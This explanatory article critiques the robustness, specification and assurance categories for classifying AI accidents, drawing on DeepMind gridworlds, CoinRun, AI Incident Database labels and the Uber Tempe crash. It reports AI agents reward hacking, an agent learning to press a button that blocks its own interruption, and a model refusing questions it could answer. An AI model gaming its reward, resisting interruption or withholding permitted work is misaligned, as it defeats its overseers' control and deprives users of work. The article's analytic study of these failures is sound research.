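# Robustness, specification and assurance as categories of AI accident: critiques and alternatives

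## The three categories and where they came from

An AI accident is harm that an AI system causes without anyone intending it, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian or a face recognition system leading police to arrest an innocent man. Analysts can sort these accidents by the damage, by the industry, or by what went wrong in the system. One scheme of the last kind has three categories. Roughly, in a robustness failure the system could not cope with its inputs, in a specification failure it was pursuing the wrong goal, and in an assurance failure nobody could properly monitor or stop it.

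This three-way split began as a way to organise research topics at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In July 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, turned it into a list of the ways AI systems fail, which CSET later used to label real incidents. Unlike organising research topics, labelling incidents depends on whether people can tell from the public record of an accident which kind of failure it was.

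### CSET's three kinds of failure

Arnold and Toner wrote *AI Accidents* (2021) for American policymakers. Machine learning (software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer) was moving into cars, hospitals, power plants and weapons, and they considered it powerful but fragile. They wanted the government to gather information on accidents and near misses, fund more safety research, develop standards and testing, and work with other countries. They illustrated the danger with short invented stories, most of them adapted from real events, and grouped the stories by type of failure. They wrote that an unexpected failure "often fits into one of" the three types.

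In a robustness failure, a system malfunctions because it receives abnormal or unexpected inputs. In one of the stories, a company teaches its driverless taxis to brake whenever their cameras detect a human face close to the windscreen. Engineers test this by stepping in front of speeding taxis on a range with no posters, and the taxis brake. The company then sends the update to every taxi while buses in several cities are carrying advertisements for a Bruce Springsteen tour. The taxis mistake the singer's printed face for a pedestrian and stop short whenever they come near a bus, causing thousands of collisions.

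Arnold and Toner consider AI systems especially likely to malfunction when the conditions of use differ, even subtly, from those of training. A difference between the training data and the data the system receives in use is called distributional shift. In another story, a developer trains and tests a skin cancer app mainly on data from northern Europe. The app then misses cancers on dark skin, and hundreds of people die as a result. Dark skin is an ordinary input that is unexpected only by comparison with the training data, so anyone applying CSET's definition has to know something about what that data contained.

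In a specification failure, by contrast, the system may work very well, but towards something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. Designers give a machine learning system a rule that stands in for what they want. Arnold and Toner's example, for a program that finds photos of cats, is to minimise the number of photos wrongly labelled "cat". A program could satisfy that rule perfectly by never labelling anything a cat, but it would then find no cats. The specification brief in CSET's introductory series *Key Concepts in AI Safety* compares the problem to the story of King Midas and to what economists call the principal–agent problem, in which someone delegates a task to a person whose understanding or incentives differ from their own.

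In this invented example, the managers of a computer chip factory install an optimiser that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They tell it to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line this quarter. The optimiser sends an odd series of commands to the factory's six lithography machines, worth more than $100 million each, and the machines overheat and melt. With no chips to package, the packaging line never starts, so it can't have an unplanned outage. Researchers use the term reward hacking when a system meets its objective exactly as worded but fails to do what was intended.

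In CSET's definition, an assurance failure occurs when the people around a system cannot adequately monitor or control it while it operates. Arnold and Toner imagine an airliner descending into Dallas when faulty wiring disrupts its heading indicator. The autopilot responds by banking hard. The pilots pull back on the control wheel, but a "smart stabilization" feature softens any sudden movement of the wheel, and the plane crashes into a hotel. Arnold and Toner modelled this scenario on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which they point out does not use machine learning. The category also includes systems too complex to test exhaustively, decisions that nobody can explain, bad user interfaces, and operators who see something strange but do nothing because the software has always been right before.

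### The 2017 test

Researchers were sorting AI failures by cause before DeepMind and CSET drew up their schemes. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) matched four ways of failing to four fields of research. Verification concerns whether the engineers built the system right, and validity whether they built the right system. Security concerns whether outsiders can manipulate the system, and control whether people can still correct it once it is running.

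*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) classifies accidents by where the process went wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, which causes harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. The designer may have a way of judging what is right but find it impractical to consult often. Or the objective may be fine, but the system learns badly from too little data or poorly chosen data. The paper's running example is an office cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for an office free of messes, it may disable its own vision so that it finds none. If it is moved to a factory floor, cleaning habits that were harmless in the office may become dangerous.

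A year later a group at DeepMind reduced a distinction of this kind to a comparison between two functions. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a set of very small simulated worlds, each a grid of at most ten cells by ten, in which a software agent moves one cell at a time. By default the agent loses a point with every step, and in several of the worlds it earns 50 points for reaching a goal. Each world has two scoring rules. The reward function, R, gives a number for every action the agent can take in every state of the world, and the agent learns to make the total as large as possible. The performance function, R*, also scores the agent's behaviour, but the agent never sees it. It captures what the designers actually want, safety included. The test is then short:

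- if R = R*, the problem is one of robustness;
- if R and R* differ, the problem is one of specification.

A boat race shows how the reward and R* can differ. The designers want the agent to sail round the track, so it earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. R* measures how far round it gets. But the agent can collect just as much reward by stepping back and forth on a single tile. Leike and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both ended up doing this.

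To test distributional shift, the researchers built a world with a lake of lava. Once the agent had learned a safe route to the goal, they moved the crossing by one cell and tested it again. The scoring stayed the same, and an agent that reached the goal would still satisfy both R and R*. After a million steps of training, the agents sometimes ran straight at the lava in the altered world, where Rainbow averaged −72.5 points per attempt and A2C averaged −78.5.

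The test also puts deliberate attacks under robustness. In one room of another world, a foe guesses which of two boxes the agent will open and puts the reward in the other. The foe makes reward harder to get, but R and R* remain the same function. Leike and colleagues also class safe exploration (not doing damage while still learning) and self-modification, where an agent's actions can alter its own program, as robustness problems.

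"AI Safety Gridworlds" classed reward gaming as a specification problem, along with unwanted side effects, agents that behave differently when no supervisor is present, and agents that disable their off switch. The off-switch environment has a narrow corridor where the agent faces a 50% chance of an interruption that ends its progress. The agent can prevent the interruption by pressing a button, but this makes its route longer. Pressing the button earns the highest reward, although the designers would like the agent not to do it. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow did not because of how that algorithm learns.

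Leike and colleagues used the division to argue that safety research should give specification problems higher priority than robustness problems. An agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, because it collects more reward as it becomes more robust. It has no such incentive to correct a faulty reward function, because the correction would not increase its reward under that function.

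They could apply their test because they had written both functions themselves. They acknowledged that outside the laboratory R* exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wants, and that neither the agent nor the designer can access it as a function. After a real accident, an investigator would have to reconstruct R* from what people say they wanted. The investigator would often lack R as well, unless the company released it.

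### From research areas to kinds of accident

The 2017 scheme had no category corresponding to assurance. Leike and colleagues had left out interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, and formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system behaves within set limits. They thought both important but found them hard to express as gridworlds. In September 2018 Pedro Ortega, who had worked on the gridworlds, and Vishal Maini, with colleagues at DeepMind, published a framework that added assurance to robustness and specification. It was the first post on the laboratory's new safety research blog. A colleague's announcement, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018), quoted the post's description of the three categories as "areas of technical AI safety" broad enough to give "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research".

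*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) summarises the framework using a robot vacuum cleaner. The robot has a specification problem if it earns reward for collecting dirt and discovers that it can puncture its bag and collect the same dirt forever. It has a robustness problem if it breaks a vase, which was absent from its training data. Assurance covers whether people can interpret how the robot makes decisions and turn it off easily and safely.

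So the off switch, a specification problem in 2017, appears in this summary under assurance. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind research agenda from November 2018 that cites both the gridworlds and the new framework, still put it under specification. This inconsistency does little harm to research, since one person can study why an agent would try to avoid interruption and another how an operator can be sure of interrupting it, whether their papers are classified under different categories or under both.

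CSET adopted the framework openly, and Arnold and Toner thank Ortega, Maini and the DeepMind safety team for developing it. Elsewhere, CSET continued to use it, more or less, as a guide to research. CSET's overview in the *Key Concepts* series groups "problems in AI safety" under the same three names. When CSET counted research papers in 2022, it drew on the 2018 post for its own categories of robustness, interpretability and reward learning (methods by which a system learns what its objective should be), and warned that AI safety has no clear boundaries and that these three categories did not cover all of it. The accidents brief instead applies robustness, specification and assurance to things that happen to systems, so a particular crash could now be called a robustness failure, whereas robustness had previously been a subject of research.

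Classifying accidents requires more precise definitions than grouping research does. Two research areas can share a topic without much harm, but anyone counting how many accidents were robustness failures has to assign each accident to a category, and a second person with the same evidence should choose the same one. Allowing several labels per accident helps, but labellers still have to agree on when to add one.

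The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of AI incidents, built mainly from press reports and other open sources. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm implicating an AI system, and the database records such allegations without ruling on every factual claim. The guide includes rules for assigning cases. For example, if a robot starts moving dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, editors should count the event as a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, they usually should not, because a built-in safeguard worked. Atherton and McGregor offer no such rule for their looser division into misuse, failure and security, headings they call analytical aids that may overlap.

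Arnold and Toner gave definitions and stories but no procedure for choosing between categories, and some of their stories could fit more than one. They wrote that failures "often" fit the three categories, which leaves room for failures that fit none or several. This level of precision was probably enough for a brief meant to show policymakers how AI can go wrong.

The meaning of assurance also varied somewhat. In CSET's overview, assurance means that human operators can easily analyse and understand the system, and it excludes operator training. In the accidents brief, it concerns monitoring and control, including, in large part, the problem of operators trusting the machine too much. Usage has since become broader still. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines assurance as the whole process of determining whether a system performs as expected,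 which requires appropriate specification, among other things.

The categories' origins in research also explain an oddity in CSET's robustness category. Arnold and Toner distinguish accidents, their subject, from intentional misuse of AI, yet one of their robustness stories is about an attack. In it, insurgents steal the source code of an American targeting system and work out which painted patterns it classifies as "enemy" and which as "non-enemy". They paint the "non-enemy" patterns on their own vehicles and the "enemy" patterns on school buses, and air force analysts order strikes that kill 140 children.

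For the Air Force this is an accident, since nobody there meant to hit a school bus, but the insurgents intended it. Researchers have good reason to study accidental and deliberately caused failures together, because a vision system that misses a stop sign when it has a few stickers on it is fragile, whether a vandal or a strong wind put them there. Grouping the two is more awkward in a count of accidents, because a robustness total would mix sabotage with bad luck unless intent was also recorded.

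## Where the categories overlap

Some accidents fit two of CSET's three definitions, and a few fit all three. Stricter wording could remove some of this overlap, but the rest is harder to remove because two reasonable definitions can put the same failure in different categories.

### Three levels of specification

CSET's December 2021 specification brief, by Tim Rudner and Helen Toner, separates three levels. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description of everything the designer wants. The design specification is the stand-in the designer builds into the system. The revealed specification is what the system does in the real world. In their example, a robot should ideally move a mug within a certain time and break nothing. The design specification might be a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug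 in the wrong place.

The design can differ from the ideal, as when the robot spills the coffee because the formula leaves out what is in the mug. The behaviour can also differ from the design. If the formula is fine but the robot misjudges a distance because the kitchen is brighter than any room it trained in, most people would call this a robustness failure.

The brief often skips the design specification and compares the ideal specification directly with the revealed one. If any gap between those two counts as a specification problem, almost every accident would qualify, including the driverless taxi that brakes for Bruce Springsteen's face on a bus, since nobody wanted it to do that. CSET also lists situations the designer did not foresee as one reason good design specifications are hard to write, although its robustness category is about such situations.

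However, Rudner and Toner acknowledge in the brief that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm, either because its designer is malicious or indifferent or because it fails "in some way that is not related to specification". They evidently did not mean the category to cover every harm. It is more sensible to keep "specification failure" for cases where the design differs from the ideal, as the R and R* test does. To apply this narrower reading, though, an investigator has to find out what the developer told the system to optimise.

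### Unrepresentative data

The narrower reading still leaves it unclear whether the training data are part of the design. Arnold and Toner put the skin cancer app, which learned mainly from northern European data, under robustness. The specification brief describes a real tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The tool learned from the résumés of people Amazon had hired. After several months, engineers found that it rated résumés lower if they included phrases such as "women's chess club captain". CSET suggests that this could be seen as misspecification, because finding applicants who resemble past hires is a different goal from finding strong candidates.

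Amazon needed to know who would be good at the job, but its data recorded whom it had hired, so more hiring records would have had the same flaw. The skin app's data recorded the right thing, whether a patch of skin was cancerous, but for too narrow a group of patients, so more data from other patients would probably have helped.

But the specification brief makes this distinction hard to maintain. It explains that designers of image classifiers ask for the model that makes the fewest mistakes on a given set of training images, as a proxy for a model that classifies any image correctly. By that description, the choice of images is part of the proxy, so an app that learned from the wrong patients was misspecified. *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), explicitly uses "task specification" in a broad sense that includes the choice of training environment.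 The organisers of *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 workshop at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, sorted research topics under the same three headings as CSET. They listed sampling bias under specification and low overlap between training and test data under robustness, and the skin app has both problems.

### Systems that resist interruption

In the gridworlds, an agent that pressed the button to prevent its own interruption had a specification problem. Leike and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, using a learned reward to teach the agent that disabling any interruption mechanism is bad. Arnold and Toner instead discuss resistance to control as an assurance problem, because it is one reason people may be unable to step in. They say a system might resist by design or because it learned to during training.

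Both classifications are correct, because specification concerns why the agent pressed the button and assurance concerns what its operators lost when it did. The ICLR workshop listed interruptibility under assurance but explained the problem in terms of reward, since an agent may learn to avoid interruptions if they lower its score.

CSET puts its story about the airliner over Dallas under assurance because the pilots can't correct the autopilot's hard bank. The bank itself, a response to faulty wiring, also fits CSET's definition of a robustness failure.

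### How a failure starts and why nobody stops it

The same thing happens in the other assurance stories. In one, Arnold and Toner imagine a tanker with a computer vision system that spots obstacles in poor visibility better than any human, and captains have begun to skip the traditional lookout occasionally. One foggy night, the system fails to sound an alarm as the ship nears half-submerged debris. The debris tears open the hull, and carcinogenic chemicals spill out. The company's engineers still don't know why the system missed the debris, which may have been unlike anything in the training data. In that case, the accident began with a robustness failure, and the missing lookout explains only why nobody compensated for it.

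In another story, New York's hospitals use software trained on past occupancy records to decide where to send ambulances. It works well through November and December. When the new year begins, it starts sending ambulances from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens, and some patients die in the traffic outside. The dispatchers notice the odd pattern but leave it alone, because the software's strange decisions have always turned out well before. Something about the change of date presumably caused the failure, although Arnold and Toner don't say what. They put the story under assurance because the dispatchers didn't intervene.

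Arnold and Toner put a similar story, about a chemical plant, under robustness. A windstorm disrupts several sensors, but the control software keeps reporting that it is safe to leave the exhaust vents open. The operators have come to trust the software, so they leave the vents open, and chlorine gas escapes towards the city centre. Here too, an unusual condition causes the software to fail, and people who trust it don't correct it. The stories are in different categories mainly because Arnold and Toner were using the chemical plant to make a point about bad inputs and the others to make a point about misplaced trust.

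Assurance failures can also start accidents. A confusing display could lead a crew to steer a sound ship into danger, and Arnold and Toner mention that people have blamed poor interfaces for collisions involving US Navy ships. More often, assurance explains why a failure went uncorrected, while the other two categories explain why it occurred. Someone who has to pick one category for the tanker is therefore choosing whether to record why the failure occurred or why it went uncorrected.

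### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization happens when a system learns from a correct reward and keeps its skills in new conditions, but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In the earlier cases, an investigator with complete records could mostly resolve the classification by deciding which part of the accident to label. Goal misgeneralization is harder to classify because robustness and specification are rival labels for the same behaviour.

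The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

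"Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favor learning one goal over the other. To see whether an agent was aiming for the wall or just moving right, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time.

The agents still collected many coins, since any agent that runs through a level will hit some by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends could explain the difference. Someone who saw only the 59% figure might conclude that the agent was trying to get the coin but often failed.

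This is a robustness problem by the R and R* test, because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. CSET's wording suggests a specification failure instead. The agent was trying to achieve something subtly different from what its designers intended, which is almost word for word the definition of that category. CSET's robustness definition also partly fits, since the coin's new position was an unexpected input, but "malfunction" is an odd word for an agent that ran the course so well.

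Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization by how the agent scores on its training reward. An agent with a misspecified reward still scores highly when it misbehaves, as the gridworld boat did when it collected points on a single tile, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly. This is a good test for a developer, who can run the original reward function on the bad behaviour, but it is of little use to someone working from a news report.

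Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also classify goal misgeneralization as a robustness problem, calling it "a specific form of robustness failure". They use the same three levels as CSET's specification brief (ideal, design and behaviour). A gap between ideal and design is specification gaming, also called outer misalignment, and a gap between design and behaviour is goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment.

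One of their examples shows how different the failures within the robustness category can still be. An agent in a simulated 3D world had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they paired it with a bot that always took a wrong order, it followed that bot skilfully and collected one penalty after another. An agent that did nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1, so skilfully following the wrong bot was the worse failure. The R and R* test puts both failures under robustness, but CSET's definitions would probably put the stuck agent under robustness and the misled one under specification.

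Even people close to a system may be unable to tell which gap caused a failure. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave one user detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected that the model had seen few harmful questions in training and had learned to give informative answers to everything. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the feedback itself was wrong. One of the model's developers guessed that ratings of such answers had been inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues left the question open.

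*Pop quiz*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an informal quiz in which more than ten full-time alignment researchers classified two failure scenarios. Most called the first outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment, even though the second was the first with more information added. The group was small, but they were specialists, and extra detail should not have turned a clear case of one into a clear case of the other.

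Researchers have since produced similar failures in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained small open models on a version where the right answer was always option A. As in CoinRun, every reward was correct. They tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers shuffled. After ordinary training, Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67% right and chose A 33% of the time. After the all-A training, it got about 26% right and chose A 99% of the time. Larger Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut.

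Some of the models could still do the maths. In one answer, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but then chose A. Mishra and colleagues call the failure goal misgeneralization in their abstract but use "reward hacking" in their title, a term which writers on language models use for a broader family of such behaviour. CSET treats reward hacking as a type of specification problem, so a labeller could pick a different category depending on which term they went by.

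In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model to fail. They put one of two labels in front of otherwise identical multiple-choice questions, and taught the model to imitate two characters, each of whom answered questions with one label and refused those with the other. They then rewarded correct answers only on questions with the first label. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the others fell from 40% to zero because the model now refused them all. The set-up is artificial, as Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge. The model had not lost the ability to answer the questions it refused, but a user who saw only the refusals could easily have thought that it had.

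### One app, three labels

All three labels can fit a single failure of the skin cancer app, as an example with invented numbers shows. The app is right 94% of the time on light skin and 60% on dark skin. Dark skin accounts for only 3% of the cases in the developer's tests, compared with 15% in public use.

| | Light skin | Dark skin | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| App's accuracy | 94% | 60% | |
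| Share of cases in testing | 97% | 3% | 93.0% |
| Share of cases in use | 85% | 15% | 88.9% |

The overall figures are weighted averages, 0.97 × 94 + 0.03 × 60 = 93.0 in testing and 0.85 × 94 + 0.15 × 60 = 88.9 in use.

The share of dark-skinned patients was five times what was expected, and the app's average accuracy fell by about four points. An analyst who compares the two bottom rows would therefore call this a robustness failure caused by distributional shift, and the natural fix would have been to gather many more images of dark skin before launch. But the shift explains only the fall in the average. The app's accuracy for dark-skinned patients was the same 60% in the developer's own tests.

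Another analyst might blame the objective. If the developer trained and selected the app for average accuracy, its accuracy on dark skin hardly affected its score. Raising accuracy on dark skin from 60% to 90% would have added 0.9 points to the test score, and raising accuracy on light skin by one point would have added slightly more. This is a specification failure, because the developer wanted an app that works for everybody but chose an objective that rewards average accuracy. Weighting the two groups equally would have given the app a score of 77% instead of 93%, and the developer would have had a strong reason to improve it.

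The failure also fits assurance, since nobody checked the results by skin tone. In use, the app gets 1,110 of 10,000 cases wrong. Dark-skinned patients account for 15% of the cases but more than half of the errors (600). A breakdown by group would have shown this, and the developer could have withdrawn the app for those patients while it worked on a better one.

Any of the three fixes would have reduced the harm. Knowing all the numbers doesn't help analysts choose a label, because they agree about what happened and disagree only about what the developer should have done.

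### The split as a guide to remedies

One defence of the three-way split is that it may be more useful as a guide to what would help than as a theory of causes. In that case, giving one accident several labels is not a problem. Engineers would look at training data and stress tests for a robustness problem, at the objective for a specification problem, and at monitoring, displays and off switches for an assurance problem.

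The guide works well for CoinRun. Engineers who accept that the reward was right will leave it alone and vary the levels. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. An engineer who called the problem a specification failure might have wasted time rewriting a reward that was already correct.

The guide is less reliable elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to reduce goal misgeneralization by changing what training optimises. Ordinary training maximises average reward over the training levels. The alternative minimises regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, in the situations where that gap is largest. This gives rare levels more influence on training, although current versions of the method do not always prevent the problem. The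 reward for each action stays the same, so the problem still counts as robustness under the R and R* test, but the remedy is a change of objective. Conversely, the off switch in the gridworlds was a specification problem, but Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow left the button alone as long as it learned from the actions it actually took during an interruption. This required a small change to the algorithm and none to the reward.

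Allowing several labels does remove the most arbitrary choices between categories. The airliner case can count under both robustness and assurance, and nobody has to decide whether the tanker's vision system or its missing lookout was the real cause. For a company reviewing its own accident with access to the training data and objective, checking all three categories is a sensible way to avoid stopping at the first explanation.

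The drawback is that label totals no longer measure how often each cause occurred. If a robustness label means that better handling of unfamiliar inputs would have helped, the total reflects judgements about how often that remedy might have worked, not how many accidents began with an unfamiliar input. Assurance totals are especially hard to interpret, because closer monitoring would have limited the damage in almost any accident. Labellers would need a threshold, such as whether somebody had a realistic chance to notice the problem and step in, and CSET's definition doesn't include one.

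## What happened when real incidents were labelled

In July 2021, the same month that CSET published its three categories, the AI Incident Database launched a set of labels that applied them to real accidents. This set, CSETv0, was the database's first complete one. CSET designed it, and a changing group of Georgetown students filled it in. McGregor (2021) explains in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that CSET labelled every incident then in the database. There were 100, close to the 92 that Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, had counted in the database that spring.

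The 100 incidents were not a fair sample of AI accidents. Most submitters lived in English-speaking countries, and many early submitters worked for partners of the Partnership on AI, which then ran the database. McGregor considers this a major reason why Google, Facebook and Amazon appeared so often.

### The totals

One CSETv0 field asked for "Causative factors within AI system". The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives these totals and definitions:

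| Label | Incidents | Definition, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 45 | The system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer, operator or others |
| Robustness | 35 | The system operated unsafely because of its environment, or the inputs it received |
| Unknown or unclear | 22 | |
| Assurance | 16 | People could not adequately monitor or control the system during operation |

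The labels add up to 118, so some incidents had more than one. For example, the AI Incident Database lists both specification and robustness for a record about Tesla's Autopilot. That record covers multiple crashes, so the two labels may apply to different crashes.

The page doesn't give counts for combinations of labels. If the students never combined "unknown" with another label, the 96 causal labels are spread over at most 78 incidents, which leaves at least 18 labels beyond the first for each incident. An incident can have at most two extra labels, so at least nine incidents had more than one label. Specification and robustness together account for 80 labels, so at least two incidents had both. As many as 35 could have had both, in which case every robustness failure would also have been a specification failure.

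The 22 unknown cases matter more. Even if every label is right and robustness played no part wherever the students chose only other causes, any number of the unknown cases could have involved robustness, so the true total could be anywhere from 35 to 57. The same reasoning gives 45 to 67 for specification. These ranges overlap, so the data don't show which kind of failure was more common.

The definitions are also looser than those in *AI Accidents*. The robustness definition no longer requires the inputs to be abnormal or unexpected, and the specification definition is broad enough to cover almost any accident. In a separate data field, the students classed 72 of the 100 incidents as accidents, meaning that the harm arose because the system acted in an unexpected way. Most of those would seem to meet the specification definition, but only 45 incidents got the specification label, so the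 students were presumably using a narrower rule of their own.

The students marked 44 incidents as unclear when asked whether the event caused harm or was a near miss, twice as many as when asked for the technical cause. Loose definitions of the cause categories may explain the difference, since a reader can often tell from the outcome alone that a system didn't do what its owner wanted.

The robustness total may also include some sabotage. CSETv0 had a field for intent, but "deliberate or expected" applied only if the system behaved more or less as someone responsible for it expected, so an outsider's attack would probably have counted as an accident. Williams and Yampolskiy found some degree of malicious intent in eight of their 92 incidents, including two hacks and three cases in which people manipulated social media systems or bots.

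It is unclear how consistently the students applied the labels, because the CSETv0 page gives no rate of agreement. Its introduction describes two annotators classifying each incident independently, but this refers to the "second edition" of CSET's scheme, which CSET developed and applied between June 2022 and June 2024. The same text introduces the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, so it is not evidence that two people labelled each incident in CSETv0.

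Even a fairly high rate of agreement could mislead, because some agreement happens by chance. If two students each gave the robustness label to 35 of the 100 incidents at random, they would agree on about 55 (0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545). Agreement on 70 would therefore be only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

### What press reports leave out

To classify a failure as a robustness problem, an investigator needs to know what data the system learned from, what inputs it received, and what conditions its developer meant it to handle. Press reports usually describe the scene of an accident, which gives a rough idea of the inputs, and some quote the company on what the system was for. The reports rarely describe the training data, and often omit what kind of software was involved. When the students tagged the tools and techniques behind each incident, their most common tag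 was "machine learning", which they used for only 19 incidents.

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed what editors learned from more than 750 incidents. They distinguish facts that are unavailable to outsiders, such as a model's exact configuration, from facts that nobody can recover. A company may not have logged what its system received, or someone may have destroyed the logs. Customers may also have modified the system. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect some facts to be missing even if governments make reporting mandatory.

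They also point out that blaming an AI system for harm means claiming that the harm would not have happened if the system had behaved differently. Labelling the incident a robustness failure adds a second counterfactual claim, that the system would have behaved safely with the inputs its developer expected. A developer can often test this by running the system again, but someone who has only a newspaper article has to guess.

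Paeth and colleagues note that reports on repeated crashes of the same vehicle model often lack the technical details needed to tell the crashes apart, even though one car may have braked for no reason and another may have misread a stop sign.

CSET refined the definitions, examples and questions in its second scheme, which focuses on harm. Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it, and they attribute some of the remaining variation to annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. Annotators are unlikely to agree more easily on technical causes, since reports contain less about them than about harm.

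The database's editors now avoid such judgements. In their October 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor ask editors to judge only whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The answer can be no even when no technical defect in the system has been proven. They also tell editors to leave out technical claims that the sources don't establish, and warn researchers not to treat an incident's title as a finding about its technical cause.

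They also warn against treating the database as a census, because famous companies and spectacular events are likely to be overrepresented. A robustness failure that causes a car to crash in public is much more likely to be recorded than one that causes a bank's software to misjudge an unusual loan application.

### Known and potential causes

Another labelling scheme in the database, the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), makes this uncertainty more explicit. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) introduced it in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. It records what a system was for, how it worked and which technical faults led to the harm. Labellers mark each entry as "known" or "potential", link it to a passage in the reports, and can add their reasoning.

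Annotators start with the system's goal, which press reports nearly always reveal. They then use expert knowledge and earlier incidents with the same goal to infer which methods the system probably used. Finally, they infer the likely causes of the failure from the goal, the methods and the labels on similar incidents.

Machine learning and safety specialists at PhD level labelled 41 incidents this way in a pilot. They marked 51% of their entries as only potential. That figure includes the goals, so the share was probably higher for causes alone. They found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident. CSETv0 has far fewer causes to choose from, so the averages aren't directly comparable, but the specialists clearly didn't think one cause was usually enough to explain an incident.

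GMF has no robustness label. The nearest is probably "generalization failure", which the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists as known in 68 incidents and potential in another 24 entries. "Distributional bias", known in 39 and potential in 25, could also involve robustness, as could "limited dataset", which is potential in 26. Deciding which of these to count is difficult in the same way as labelling the skin cancer app, where one set of facts supported several labels.

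The label "known" is also weaker than it sounds. It means that the labeller considered a cause almost certain, whether or not the developer confirmed it. The labels aren't independent of each other either. If labellers blame poor generalization for several self-driving crashes, the next labeller will see those judgements when considering another crash. This makes sensible use of scarce information, but an early mistake could spread, and a high count for one cause might partly reflect labellers following precedent. Pittaras and McGregor suggested setting minimum levels of agreement between labellers for later, research-grade versions of the data.

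Software now also assigns some labels. The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies the database's incidents under its own categories and shows a confidence rating for each classification. These ratings could help people decide which labels to check first, but they don't measure whether independent experts would agree.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

For one well-known incident, investigators had almost everything a labeller could want. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's sensor data and videos. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes this sequence,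 slightly simplified here:

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
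| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounds an alert and starts to slow gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time. 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 243 feet from the point of collision and travelling at 44.8 mph. By a rough calculation, it could have stopped in about 140 feet within the software's braking limits. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking across the road.

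Once the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for a second while it checked the hazard. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. By the end of that second, a collision was unavoidable, and the design did not allow maximum braking just to make a collision less severe. Uber relied on the human operator to step in, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

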